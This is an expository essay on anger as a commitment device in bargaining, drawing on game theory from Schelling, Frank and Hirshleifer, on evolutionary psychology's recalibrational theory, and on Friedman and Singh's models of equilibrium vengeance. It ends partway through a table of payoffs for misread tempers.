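# Anger as a Commitment Device in Bargaining and Cooperation

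## Why a threat of costly retaliation is hard to believe

A commitment device binds an agent in advance to an act it would otherwise not choose when the time comes. For example, a contract may include a penalty clause, or an army may burn the bridge behind it so that it can't retreat. Since the 1980s some economists and psychologists, with Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank among the earliest, have argued that anger works the same way. Angry people hit back at those who cheat them, and this often leaves them worse off, because revenge can take time and money or lead to injury, and it rarely recovers what the wrongdoer took. But fewer people may try to cheat someone who has a reputation for hitting back even when it harms him. If so, anger protects him by making him disregard the consequences to himself, even though that disregard looks irrational.

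Deterrence means preventing an act by making others expect retaliation for it. But retaliation comes after the wrong, when it cannot undo the harm and brings the victim a further loss. An agent who only counts gains and losses will therefore let the matter drop. Anyone thinking of wronging that agent can predict this, and so has no reason to believe the threat.

### Reasoning from the last move to the first

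Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this by comparing kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. For the rock, only its mass, the slope and the force of the kick matter. A person may see the kick coming, dodge it and kick back, so the kicker has to consider what that person expects and how he will respond.

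An agent's material payoff is easy to confuse with its utility. Material payoff is what the agent gains in money, resources or reproductive success, excluding any satisfaction from revenge. A utility function describes the agent's choices by assigning a higher number to the outcome it chooses than to the one it rejects. Someone who willingly spends $20 to see a cheat punished lowers her material payoff but raises her utility, because a utility function can include things other than money.

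Collins's *Emotions*, a chapter of teaching notes on behavioural economics, gives the example of a customer who threatens to complain if a company's service is bad. The company gets a payoff of 1 from good service and 2 from bad service if she doesn't complain. After bad service, the customer gets 1 if she keeps quiet and −1 if she goes to the trouble of complaining.

Backward induction solves such a game by working out what the player with the last move would do, then stepping back to the move before and assuming that whoever makes it foresees the rest. The customer moves last, and she keeps quiet because that gives her 1, while retaliating gives her −1. The company foresees this and serves her badly, which gives it 2 instead of the 1 it would get from serving her well. Her threat makes no difference because a threat is credible only if its target has reason to believe the threatener would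 carry it out, and the company has no reason to believe she would.

Suppose that complaining also brings her a satisfaction worth 3. After bad service, complaining is then worth −1 + 3 = 2 to her, against 1 for silence, so she will complain. The company foresees this and serves her well, so she never has to complain. The added 3 is a retribution term, the part of a utility function that makes an agent willing to accept a loss to harm someone who has wronged it. Her material payoffs are unchanged, so complaining would still be costly punishment, meaning that she would lower her own material payoff to reduce the company's.

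### Schelling on binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling reached the same conclusion by asking how people win negotiations. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school from reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself. He then saw it repeatedly in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

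His example is a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Saying that he won't go higher is useless if the seller knows that he would. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. The seller, who can see the bet, can only take $16,000 or keep the house, so the buyer is better off for having given up the option to pay more.

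Schelling saw that the scheme could fail if the seller paid the third party a modest sum to call off the bet. It also fails if the seller is "enraged and withholds the house in sheer spite". Schelling mentions the rage only in passing, but a buyer who knew that the seller had that kind of temper would not have tried the trick. Nor could the buyer get around the seller's temper by paying off a third party, as the seller could with the bet.

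The bet fixes what the buyer will do whatever the seller does, while a threat fixes how a person will react to what someone else does. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) defines a threat as the assertion that one will do something in a given situation that one would plainly prefer not to do if that situation arose. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is only giving a warning, since he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he would rather not. If someone says he will blow up himself and his companion unless the companion closes the window, the companion can leave it open, unless the speaker has left himself no choice.

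Under the distinction between threats and warnings, an angry person whose utility function already contains a large enough retribution term is warning rather than threatening when she says she will retaliate. Her incentives changed before she spoke, so she only has to get others to believe a true statement.

Schelling argues that someone who threatens costly retaliation has no incentive to carry it out, either before the event or after it. Once the threat has failed to deter, it has no deterrent value, and both sides would like to be rid of it. Yet the more certain it is beforehand that the threatener would retaliate, the less likely he is to have to.

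When the same people deal with each other repeatedly, a threat of costly retaliation can be believable without anger. An insurance company that fights a small claim in court may lose money on that case but gain on the next hundred, because future claimants will have heard about it. Those later gains are part of the material payoff of retaliating now. The threat is harder to believe when the parties deal only once, or when nobody else will hear of the wrong.

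In his only sentence on revenge, Schelling suggests that a threatener might pretend to want it so badly that it outweighs the damage to himself, though this is probably easiest for people who really are vengeful. He makes a similar point about a stranger on someone's porch who threatens to stab himself unless he is given $10, and who is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. Schelling concludes more generally in his 1960 book that being visibly rational is sometimes a handicap, and that it "may be perfectly rational to wish oneself not altogether rational".

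### The ultimatum game with ten dollars

The ultimatum game reduces the problem to two moves. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If she accepts, each player takes the proposed share, and if she rejects, both get nothing. They cannot haggle or play a second round. In the example here, the sum is 10 dollars, and the proposer must offer a whole number of dollars, at least 1.

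A responder who cares only about money will accept any positive offer at the last move, because even 1 dollar is more than the zero she would get by refusing. The proposer foresees this, offers 1 dollar, and keeps 9.

She might announce that she will reject anything below 5. If the proposer believed her and offered 5, they would be in equilibrium, meaning that neither could gain by changing strategy while the other's stayed the same. The proposer would get nothing by offering less, and she would lose 5 by rejecting. But this equilibrium depends on her rejecting an offer of 1, which the proposer never makes in it, and if he did make it, she would take the dollar. Backward induction rules out equilibria of this kind. An equilibrium that survives it is called subgame perfect, and with this responder, the only one gives the proposer 9 and her 1.

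Now suppose the responder resents low offers, and the satisfaction of leaving a greedy proposer with nothing is worth $3.50 to her whenever she rejects an offer below half. She rejects offers of $1, $2 and $3 because each is less than $3.50, but she accepts $4. A proposer who knows this offers $4 and keeps $6. Her temper earns her $3 more than the calm responder gets, without her having to reject anything.

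If the proposer does not know this, he offers 1. She rejects it, and both get nothing. Rejecting is the better choice by her own utility function (3.50 versus 1), but she ends up with a dollar less than the calm responder, who accepts the offer.

| Responder | What the proposer believes | Offer | Proposer's dollars | Responder's dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only for money | Cares only for money | 1, accepted | 9 | 1 |
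| Angry at offers below half | Angry | 4, accepted | 6 | 4 |
| Angry at offers below half | Cares only for money | 1, rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Cares only for money | Angry | 4, accepted | 6 | 4 |

The last row shows mimicry, in which a calm responder passes for an angry one. She collects the same 4 dollars without the risk that anger will lead her to take costly revenge.

Proposers will often have only partial information about the responder. Suppose that the proposer cannot tell an angry responder from a calm one but knows that he meets an angry one with probability *p*, and that he wants as much money as possible on average. If he offers 4, both kinds accept and he keeps 6. If he offers 1, he keeps 9 when the responder is calm and gets nothing when she is angry, which averages 9(1 − *p*). Offers of 2 and 3 are worse than 1 because the angry responder rejects them too, and offers above 4 give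 away more than he needs to. Offering 4 is therefore better than offering 1 when 9(1 − *p*) is below 6, that is, when *p* exceeds one third.

When fewer than a third of responders are angry, proposers offer everyone $1, which calm responders accept and angry ones reject, leaving them with nothing. When more than a third are angry, proposers offer everyone $4, and all responders accept. Angry responders earn no more than calm ones in either case. Anger in the population can raise offers for everyone, but an angry responder earns more than a calm one only if proposers can at least sometimes tell them apart.

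The outcome also depends on how much satisfaction she gets from rejecting an offer. If rejecting were worth only 50 cents to her, she would accept 1 like anyone else. If it were worth 4.50, she would hold out for 5, but a proposer who could not identify her would offer that much only if he thought that more than four in nine responders were like her. An angrier responder therefore gets a larger share when the proposer gives in, but a proposer who cannot identify such responders will give in only if he believes they are more common.

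### What has to be true for the temper to pay

The angry responder can earn her extra 3 dollars without bluffing only if she still prefers to reject an offer of 1 dollar when it is in front of her. If the satisfaction of rejecting it fades by then, or if a friend can talk her into accepting, she will take the dollar, and a proposer who knows this will offer it. The proposer must also know about her disposition to reject low offers before he makes his offer. Economists use the term observability for how well others can tell an agent's true preferences before dealing with that agent.

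A responder whose temper binds her without anyone knowing about it ends up with nothing, while one whose temper doesn't bind her, and whom proposers read correctly, still gets 1 dollar, the same as the calm responder. Schelling made the same point about the house buyer, whose bet needlessly gives up flexibility unless the seller can see and understand it. In the familiar story about Cortez, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he burned the ships that could have carried his men away from Mexico and made sure the Aztecs could watch.

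### Feeling, disposition and display

In everyday speech, "anger" can mean three things that play different roles in this argument. One is an episode, the state a person is in for some minutes or hours after an offence. Another is a lasting disposition to retaliate, which a person has even when nobody has offended her. The third is a display, such as a scowl, a raised voice or a slammed door.

In the ten-dollar game, the responder's disposition to anger can deter a low offer only if the proposer believes in it before he makes the offer. Her anger at an offer of $1 comes too late to change it, because he has no further move. In humans, the episode of anger may well be what makes the disposition binding, by making rejection feel worth the lost money. But when a responder whom everyone thought placid rejects an offer in anger, she loses both players money without having deterred the low offer.

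An episode of anger can influence the other side if there is another move to come. In *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, Reed and DeScioli (2017) describe a house seller who gets a lowball offer, becomes enraged, insists on the list price and storms out when the buyer quibbles. The buyer can still raise his bid, and he has a reason to if he thinks the seller is now too angry to accept a middling price, provided the anger lasts until the next offer. Reed and DeScioli add that an internal commitment of this kind must be displayed to influence anyone.

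A disposition to retaliate, or to harm oneself, does not strictly need anger. Schelling reprints a passage from Mountstuart Elphinstone's *History of India* about the Bhats and Charans, revered bards who carried bullion through country where even a strong escort could not have protected it. If someone approached the treasure, the bard threatened to gash himself with a dagger and, if all else failed, drive it into his heart. The disgrace, and the dread of being responsible for a bard's death, generally stopped even obstinate men. Elphinstone says that the bards never hesitated to carry out the threat, because the standing of their caste depended on it. He may exaggerate, but the bards' settled and widely known readiness to harm themselves protected the bullion without anyone having to be angry.

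Displays can also occur without the other two. A calm bargainer can scowl, and he has a motive to, since the table shows that he gets 4 dollars instead of 1 if the scowl works. How often it works depends on how hard anger is to fake, which backward induction cannot determine. Schelling guessed that a sophisticated negotiator may find it difficult to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man.

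## The argument that anger makes threats believable, and its critics

A decade after Schelling, the biologist Robert Trivers offered an explanation of why people have tempers, a question Schelling had not asked, although Trivers's subject was helping rather than bargaining. *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (Trivers, 1971) explained how natural selection could favour helping an unrelated person who may help in return. A cheat can easily exploit people who enjoy helping their friends by taking the help and giving nothing back. Trivers argued that selection therefore also favoured "moralistic aggression", meaning indignation at people who don't reciprocate and a readiness to hurt them. It stops the helper from continuing to help a cheat and frightens the cheat into behaving better. In extreme cases the victim may injure, exile or kill the cheat.

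Trivers noticed that this aggression often looks out of proportion to the offence. He argued that small inequities add up over a lifetime, so reacting violently to the first one discovered may bring a net benefit. On this account, the angry helper resembles Schelling's insurance company that fights small claims, because a patient person calculating her own interest would retaliate too. This gives a reason for anger to exist, but it is not yet the commitment argument, in which anger helps a person because it makes her do something that will not benefit her even later.

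### Regard that depends on conduct

In *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished two ways of caring about another person's payoff. "Affections," such as benevolence and malevolence, stay the same whatever the other person does, while "passions," such as anger and gratitude, depend on how that person has acted.

In a simple example, a man can take something worth 3 to him from his neighbour. Whether or not he does, she can then pay 1 to destroy 4 of his wealth. Her utility is her own payoff plus *r* times his, where *r* is her regard for him. Hurting him changes her utility by −1 − 4*r*, so she will do it only if *r* is below −1/4.

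If *r* is zero, she never hurts him, and he takes the 3. If she hates him and *r* is always −1/2, she hurts him in either case. He ends up with −4 if he leaves her property alone and 3 − 4 = −1 if he takes it, so her hatred doesn't deter him. If *r* is zero while he behaves and falls to −1/2 once he steals, he gets 0 by behaving and −1 by stealing, so he leaves her property alone. Her anger protects her only because it depends on what he does. Gratitude would work the same way for promises, by raising *r* after a kindness until she is willing to return it at a loss to herself.

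The neighbour must also move last. Hirshleifer had made this point ten years earlier about Gary Becker's theorem that a selfish child has a reason to act in the whole family's interest if a generous parent will share out money afterwards. King Lear gave his kingdom away first, so his daughters then had no reason to treat him well. Similarly, a victim's anger may do little to deter a wrongdoer who can strike back after the victim takes revenge.

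### Why Frank needs anger to be hard to control and hard to fake

Robert Frank, also an economist, developed the argument in a 1987 article and in his 1988 book *Passions within Reason*. In the article, he argued that a self-interested man who could choose his own utility function might want one with a conscience, as long as other people could recognise it, because they would then trust him with opportunities they would not give a cheat.

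His example of anger in the book involves a $200 leather briefcase that belongs to Jones. If Smith steals it, Jones can get it back by going to court, but he will lose a day's pay of $300. Prosecuting therefore leaves Jones $100 worse off than letting Smith keep the briefcase. Smith can steal it safely if he knows that Jones cares only about money, but he will leave it alone if he knows that Jones would be outraged and would give up the day's pay to see him punished.

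Frank also argued that anger corrects impatience. Suppose that prosecuting Smith would discourage later thieves and save Jones $300 over the next few years. Prosecution is then worth its net cost of $100. But if Jones values a later dollar at only 25 cents today, the $300 feels like $75, and he drops the matter. If revenge also gives him immediate satisfaction worth $50, the total is $125 and he goes to court. *passions within reason* (2015), a blogger's summary of the book, connects this with "preference reversal", in which Jones intends to go to court while the date is far off but changes his mind when the cost is imminent.

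Anger's two roles here are easy to confuse. In the impatience case, anger makes Jones do what a patient man would have done anyway. Only the retribution term justifies prosecuting in the original case, however patient Jones is. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, complains that Frank gives too little credit to calculation, since people often behave well because others will find out. That criticism is fair where reputations are at stake, but it doesn't address single encounters.

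In both cases Jones must be unable to turn his anger off, or Smith can steal the briefcase and wait for him to calm down. His anger must also be hard to fake, or Smith could not tell him from a calm man pretending to be angry. Frank pointed to blushing and to facial muscles that few people can move at will as evidence that people show their feelings involuntarily. He also allowed that Smith could judge Jones by his reputation, without seeing his face.

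Collins doubts that trustworthiness is hard enough to fake. Many psychopaths appear trustworthy when they aren't. Perhaps cheats eventually acquire a bad name, but then, as Collins observes, people are identifying them by reputation rather than by the signal Frank described. The same doubt applies to anger, perhaps more strongly, because bullies get plenty of practice at looking angry.

Anger may also be a weak form of commitment. Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, compare an attacker driven by outrage with one who has already recorded a video announcing his plan. The outraged man may falter at the critical moment. The man who made the video is more reliable, because he and his family would be ostracized if he backed out. They call the first man's commitment subjective, because the only penalty for giving up is how he would feel, and the second man's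 objective, because the penalties come from outside. Schelling's house buyer is objectively committed by his $5,000 bet, whereas Jones's temper commits him only subjectively.

They also refuse to call an emotion a commitment device, because the phrase divides a person into a strategist who uses the emotion and a subject who feels it. This would be a serious problem if Jones had to choose his temper. But natural selection or his upbringing could have given it to him, in which case no part of him has to act as a strategist, and the remaining disagreement is only about the word "device".

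A more practical problem is that believable anger can fail to deter. In the Hatfield–McCoy feud, which the blogger's summary gives as an example of revenge that wasn't worthwhile, each family had every reason to believe that the other's anger would drive it to retaliate, yet they went on killing each other. A temper protects its owner from an opponent who weighs the consequences, but it may do little against one with the same temper, who regards the last retaliation as a fresh wrong.

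### The quarrel over constrained maximization

The most technical attack on Frank is *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, by the philosophers Don Ross and Paul Dumouchel (2004). They argue that his theory amounts to "constrained maximization", which the philosopher David Gauthier proposed in 1986, and shares its faults.

Gauthier started from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so two players who simply maximize their own points both defect and get 1 each. Gauthier's constrained maximizer cooperates with anyone she expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. Two such players who recognise each other get 3 each. Gauthier concluded that it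 is rational to adopt this disposition, and therefore rational to act on it even when defecting would earn more points.

The game theorist Ken Binmore objected in 1994 that this argument makes no sense inside the game, because the payoffs are utilities and so already cover everything a player cares about. If a player prefers cooperating to defecting for a payoff of 4, then 4 was the wrong payoff, and she was never in a prisoner's dilemma. Ross and Dumouchel agree and conclude that Frank cannot use emotions to produce cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas.

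Ross and Dumouchel are right about the prisoner's dilemma, but Frank's argument is simple to repair. Treat the numbers above as material payoffs, and suppose that a player feels guilt worth −2 when she cheats someone who cooperated. Her utility from cheating him is 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 she gets by cooperating. If he defects, she still prefers to defect. This is an assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate if the other will. Ross and Dumouchel say that emotions can serve as commitment devices in assurance games, so they and Frank end up with nearly the same game. Ross and Dumouchel call the revision drastic, but mathematically it mostly consists of keeping utility and material payoff separate, which Frank did not always do.

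Frank's argument needs even less revision for anger. Jones moves last and prosecutes because the retribution term in his utility function makes him prefer to, and Smith can foresee this. Nobody acts against his own utilities, so Binmore's objection does not apply. It would apply only if Frank insisted that Jones cares only about money and prosecutes anyway.

Ross and Dumouchel also disagree with Frank about what emotions are. They argue that emotions are social signals that depend on cultural conventions, rather than inner states, and that people use them to settle which game they are playing. On this view, a responder who reacts with fury to a low offer is telling the proposer how strongly she prefers a fair split.

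The view that displays of anger work by convention explains why people bother to make them, but it has trouble explaining why anyone believes them. A convention is enough in an assurance game, where both sides want to be understood. In bargaining, however, a responder who cares very little has an incentive to signal that she cares a lot, and a convention alone does not stop her from faking. Frank's answer is that the signal is hard to fake.

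Frank replied in the same issue of the journal with *In Defense of Sincerity Detection*, where, as its title indicates, he stood by the claim that people can tell real commitment from pretence. Ross and Dumouchel (2004) responded with *Sincerity is Just Consistency*. The title implies that a person is sincere when her displays match what she goes on to do, so others can judge her sincerity without knowing her inner state.

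For deterrence, Smith may need to know only whether Jones will prosecute, not what Jones feels. Frank has the stronger argument about threats, but Ross and Dumouchel correct him on the prisoner's dilemma. Whether people can detect sincerity is an empirical question that neither side could settle by argument.

### Elster on explaining emotions by their benefits

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, has long objected to explaining something by its benefits unless someone can show how those benefits brought it about or keep it going, and he applied the same caution to accounts of the emotions. Anger sometimes protects people, but it may have arisen for another reason, such as driving off whatever causes pain, and its use in bargaining would then be a lucky by-product.

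Frank does offer a mechanism, natural selection, but he still has to show that it worked as he supposes. Collins sketches one possible history, in which people in early societies had few chances for repeated trade and did well by grabbing what they could at once. When trade became more regular, selection added emotions that restrained this impatience. It could not replace impatience with perfect foresight because it works on whatever is already there. Collins adds that this story might not be true, which is what worries Elster.

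For the argument to hold, anger's benefits must also outweigh its drawbacks. A hot-tempered man may win most of his disputes but have fewer people willing to deal with him, so counting only the disputes would make his temper look more useful than it is. Formal models of vengeance can at least include both effects, though they cannot establish what happened in human prehistory.

### Anger as a way of getting better treatment

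Sell, Tooby and Cosmides (2009) offer a rival account in *Formidability and the logic of human anger*. They propose that anger evolved as a bargaining tool, with which an angry person threatens to harm someone or withhold benefits until that person gives her interests more weight. They call this the recalibrational theory, because anger is supposed to reset how the other person makes decisions. In Frank's account, a temper works best when nobody ever provokes it, whereas in this theory anger works after the provocation, by changing how the offender behaves next time.

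The "welfare trade-off ratio" is the weight one person gives another's welfare relative to his own. Someone with a ratio of *w* towards you will take a benefit *b* that causes you a loss *c* only if *b* is greater than *w* times *c*, so you can learn something about *w* from what he does. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Anger*, a summary by the research group behind the theory, uses the example of a ruined silk scarf. A man who used your scarf as a tourniquet to save his child's life might still value your welfare highly, but one who wiped ketchup off his face with it because he was too lazy to reach for a napkin can't value it much.

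Suppose the scarf is worth 50 to you. If saving the child is worth 10,000 to him, *w* could be anything below 200. If avoiding the reach is worth only 1 to him, *w* must be below 1/50. You lose the same amount in both cases, but only the ketchup case should make you furious.

If anger works, it should then raise the offender's *w*. According to *Aggression and Helping as Responses to Same-Sex and Opposite-Sex Rejection*, he will raise this ratio when he would lose less by doing so than through continued conflict and lost cooperation. This depends on the angry person's ability to harm or help him. If she can do neither, her anger may achieve nothing or, as *Strength is negatively associated with depression* points out, provoke retaliation.

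The theory does not remove the problem of credibility. Harming an offender can still require a large sacrifice from the angry person, and he may doubt that she will do it. Withholding benefits, however, often saves her time and money. That threat can be credible even in a model with no term for retribution.

### The study of strength and anger

Sell, Tooby and Cosmides reasoned that people with more bargaining power should get angry more readily, because their anger is more likely to work. They argued that in small ancestral societies, strong men had more power to harm others and attractive women had more power to provide benefits. They derived eleven predictions from the theory and tested them on American college students.

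The researchers measured the participants' strength, partly with weightlifting machines, and had them rate their own attractiveness. The participants also filled in questionnaires. The Philippine Star's *The Strong, the Beautiful and the Angry* (2009) lists scales for proneness to anger, history of fighting, tendency to ruminate, and belief in the usefulness of personal and political aggression.

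Stronger men were more prone to anger, had fought more, felt entitled to better treatment and said they won more of their conflicts. According to the summary of the results in *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model*, these traits, except for a history of fighting, were associated with attractiveness rather than strength among women.

The most detailed numbers come from a later review, *The Importance of Physical Strength to Human Males* (2012). Sell, Hone and Pound reanalyzed the 2009 data with chest-press and leg-press strength together as predictors. They expected chest strength to matter more because people fight mainly with the upper body.

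| Outcome | Chest press: coefficient (*p*) | Leg press: coefficient (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.33 (0.08) | 0.02 (0.93) |
| Use of physical aggression | 0.31 (0.08) | 0.09 (0.64) |

A coefficient of 0.33 means that a man one standard deviation stronger in the chest, with the same leg strength, scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on anger. The *p* value of 0.08 means that a result at least this large would occur about 8 times in 100 if there were no relationship, and researchers usually want fewer than 5. The pattern matches the theory's prediction, but both chest results miss that threshold, and the review reports no direct test of whether chest and leg strength differ in their effect. These figures weakly support the claim that upper-body strength in particular drives anger.

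The broader link between strength and anger has more evidence. The review cites similar findings from India, the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Aka of the Central African Republic. Among the Aka, other people rated each person's anger, so the result does not depend on strong men exaggerating their own anger. The attractiveness finding is less secure because the women rated themselves, and a woman who thinks highly of herself might report both good looks and a right to better treatment.

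Sell himself raises another weakness in UC Santa Barbara's *UCSB Study Links Strength and Beauty to Anger, Pro-War Attitudes*, where he says strong men could simply have learned from experience that force works for them. So the researchers also asked about war. Stronger men were more in favour of military force, although an American man's strength has no effect on how his country's army performs. Sell and his colleagues take this as a sign that anger follows the payoffs of small ancestral societies. The correlation is suggestive, but it cannot rule out that men who admire force may be more likely both to lift weights and to support wars.

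Frank could accept most of these results. Revenge harms a strong man less and his enemy more, so a temper would protect him better than it would a weak man. The link between strength and anger therefore gives little reason to prefer one account over the other.

In *The grammar of anger*, Sell, Sznycer and colleagues (2017) asked people in six cultures, including the Shuar of the Ecuadorian Amazon, what would make someone angrier. In all six, people expected more anger when the victim's loss was large, when the offender gained little, and when the offender knew whom he was harming. This fits the idea that anger responds to a low trade-off ratio.

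But anger that evolved for deterrence should follow nearly the same rules. No realistic threat would have stopped the father from saving his child, so anger at him would achieve nothing, while a small threat would have stopped the man with the ketchup. A reputation for revenge also can't deter someone who doesn't know whose scarf it is.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

One useful test of these accounts of anger is to hide the rejection from the proposer. Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game can cancel the proposer's money, and he will believe a computer fault did it. If anger is a binding taste for retribution, she should still reject a low offer, because he still loses the money. If anger exists to teach him to treat her better, or to send a social signal, rejecting is pointless because nobody else knows she did it.

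Private rejection would be weaker evidence against the recalibrational theory than its absence would be against Frank's. Sell and his colleagues could answer that in small groups the offender nearly always found out, so anger never acquired a check for secrecy. They explain the attitudes to war in the same way. Frank has no comparable answer if people calmly take the money whenever the offender won't know. Rejection would be harder for all the theories to explain in a variant where the proposer keeps his share even after the responder rejects, because she then gives up her money without harming him, and a retribution term gives her no reason to do that.

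Making responders wait tests whether anger lasts long enough to make a threat believable. If responders who have to wait an hour accept offers they would have rejected at once, a wrongdoer who can stay out of reach for an hour has little to fear. Frank's argument would then hold only for quick revenge, unless the anger returns when the victim recalls the offence. On the recalibrational account, time alone should not matter much, because the victim has a reason to stay angry as long as the offender still gives her interests too little weight and she still expects to deal with him.

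Delaying the losses from revenge is different from delaying the decision to take it. If anger exists to overcome impatience, people should need less of it when those losses come months later. They should need just as much if anger exists to make them accept a loss that no amount of patience would justify.

The accounts differ most over what ends anger. If anger is a desire to get better treatment, it should fade when the offender shows that he now takes the victim's interests seriously, even if he has not suffered. A convincing apology or an explanation that he didn't know whom he was harming should be enough to end it. Anger should persist if he has been hurt but remains contemptuous.

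If anger protects people by guaranteeing retaliation, an apology alone should not end it. Otherwise Smith could steal the briefcase, say he was sorry and keep it. If he had to return the briefcase with something extra for the trouble, the theft would be unprofitable, so anger that ended then would still deter him. A test therefore has to compare a sincere apology without any loss to the offender with a loss that leaves his attitude unchanged.

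## Models in which a taste for vengeance pays its way

All of these accounts assume that a taste for revenge has somehow done the people who have it more good than harm. But every act of revenge does the avenger some harm, so unless a vengeful temper also brings some gain, calm people should do slightly better than vengeful ones and eventually replace them. Economists have used mathematical models to work out when that gain is large enough to outweigh the harm.

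### Indirect evolution

Most of these models use indirect evolution, a method that Werner Güth and Menachem Yaari proposed in 1992. Agents choose according to their utility functions, which may contain a retribution term. Selection then depends only on material payoffs, so the kind of agent that earns more becomes more common. Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt describe this in *From Teleology to Evolution* as choice driven by subjective payoffs and selection driven by objective ones.

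When the angry responder in the ten-dollar game rejects $1, the modeller records her payoff as zero and ignores the satisfaction, worth $3.50 to her. If proposers know about her temper and offer her $4, he records $4, compared with $1 for a calm responder, and people like her become more common, perhaps because they have more children or because others copy them. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, suggest that children take their values from parents and peers.

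*Equilibrium vengeance* (Friedman and Singh, 2009) requires that people with a proposed taste earn at least as much as people with other tastes, including stronger and weaker versions of the same one. This requirement makes it harder to explain revenge by simply assuming that people enjoy it. Güth and Yaari had an easier task because they assumed that players can recognise each other's preferences. Friedman and Singh dropped that assumption, as did Huck and Oechssler.

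### A trust game that ends in revenge

Friedman and Singh's model starts with two strangers. The truster moves first and can refuse to deal, in which case both get 0. If she trusts her partner and he cooperates, both get 1. If he betrays her, he gets 2 and she gets −1. A partner who faces no punishment will betray her to get 2 instead of 1. She foresees this and refuses to deal, so both get 0 when they could have had 1.

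Friedman and Singh then give the truster a last move. After a betrayal, she can reduce her partner's payoff by any amount *h*, at a cost to herself of *c* per unit of harm. Following Hirshleifer and Frank, they make her attitude depend on his conduct, so she gets satisfaction from hurting him only if he has betrayed her. That satisfaction is *v* ln *h*, where *v* is the strength of her temper and ln is the natural logarithm. After a betrayal, she chooses *h* to maximize

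−1 − *ch* + *v* ln *h*.

The logarithm makes each further unit of harm less satisfying than the one before. Once she has inflicted *h*, a little more harm adds satisfaction at the rate *v*/*h* and costs *c* per unit. She stops when the two are equal, at *h* = *v*/*c*. The total material cost of her revenge is then *ch* = *v*, so *v* measures both that cost and the strength of her temper.

The betrayer ends up with 2 − *v*/*c*. He would have had 1 by cooperating, so betrayal leaves him worse off when *v* exceeds *c*, because the harm she does him is then greater than the 1 he gained by betraying her. If he knows that her temper is this strong, he cooperates, she trusts him, and she never has to take revenge. A bigger temptation requires a stronger temper, so if betrayal gave him 3 instead of 2 before her revenge, *v* would have to exceed 2*c*.

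The figures below use *c* = 0.5, so each unit of harm costs the avenger half a unit.

| Temper *v* | Harm to betrayer | Betrayer ends with | Victim ends with | Partner prefers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | Betray |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −1.4 | Betray |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | −1.8 | Cooperate |

At *v* = 0.8, betrayal leaves the partner with 0.4, so he would rather cooperate and get 1. At *v* = 0.4, betrayal gets him 1.2, so he betrays her, and she loses another 0.4 by taking revenge, though the prospect of it didn't deter him.

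### Why a weak temper can be worse than none

If the truster's partner can see that her temper is only 0.4, she expects him to betray her and refuses to deal, so she gets 0, as a calm person would. The extra 0.4 matters when she ends up depending on him anyway. Friedman and Singh allow for such accidents. For example, she may twist an ankle and need his help, or he may mean to cooperate but oversleep.

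Suppose each player does the opposite of what they intend 5 percent of the time. A calm truster intends to refuse, but trusts by accident in 5 percent of cases. Her partner then betrays her 95 percent of the time, so her average payoff is 0.05 × (0.05 − 0.95) = −0.045. With *v* = 0.4, she loses 1.4 instead of 1 from each betrayal, and her average falls to −0.064. With *v* = 0.8, she trusts on purpose and her partner usually cooperates, so she averages 0.95 × (0.95 − 0.05 × 1.8), or about 0.82. With *v* = 2, her average would drop to 0.76, because she would lose more by punishing accidental betrayals, and *v* = 0.8 is already enough to deter deliberate ones.

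Her payoff therefore falls as her temper rises from zero, jumps when *v* passes *c*, and then falls again. In an earlier version of the paper, also called *Equilibrium Vengeance*, Friedman and Singh (2002) plotted this curve for partners who slightly misjudge tempers. These misjudgments turn the jump into a steep slope, with the lowest payoff just below *c* and a peak just above it. People with *v* below the low point do better by becoming calmer, and people between the low point and the peak do better by becoming angrier. Friedman and Singh therefore expect a population to split into calm people, with *v* near 0, and vengeful people who share one value of *v* above *c*.

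The harm done by a weak temper depends on how the modeller writes the retribution term. With a logarithm, doing nothing is infinitely unpleasant for anyone with any temper, so even a mild temper leads to some revenge. By contrast, the ultimatum-game responder who got only 50 cents' worth of satisfaction from rejecting an offer took the dollar, and her mild temper cost her nothing. Friedman and Singh chose the logarithm for convenience. They say their main results require only that a temper's harm and cost both increase with *v* over a wide enough range.

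### Misread tempers

A partner usually has to guess whether the truster is vengeful. In Friedman and Singh's numerical example, *c* is 0.5, vengeful people have *v* = 2, everyone makes mistakes 5 percent of the time, and partners misjudge whether a truster is vengeful 10 percent of the time. A vengeful truster would harm a betrayer by 4 units, so the partner prefers to cooperate if he thinks there is more than a one in four chance that she is vengeful. His estimate depends on how she looks and on how common vengeful people are.

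| Vengeful share of trusters | What partners try to do | Vengeful truster's average payoff | Calm truster's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3.6% | Betray everyone | −0.140 | −0.045 |
| 0.2% to 13.6% | Cooperate only with trusters who look vengeful | 0.418 | −0.036 |
| 75% or more | Cooperate with everyone | 0.760 | 0.855 |

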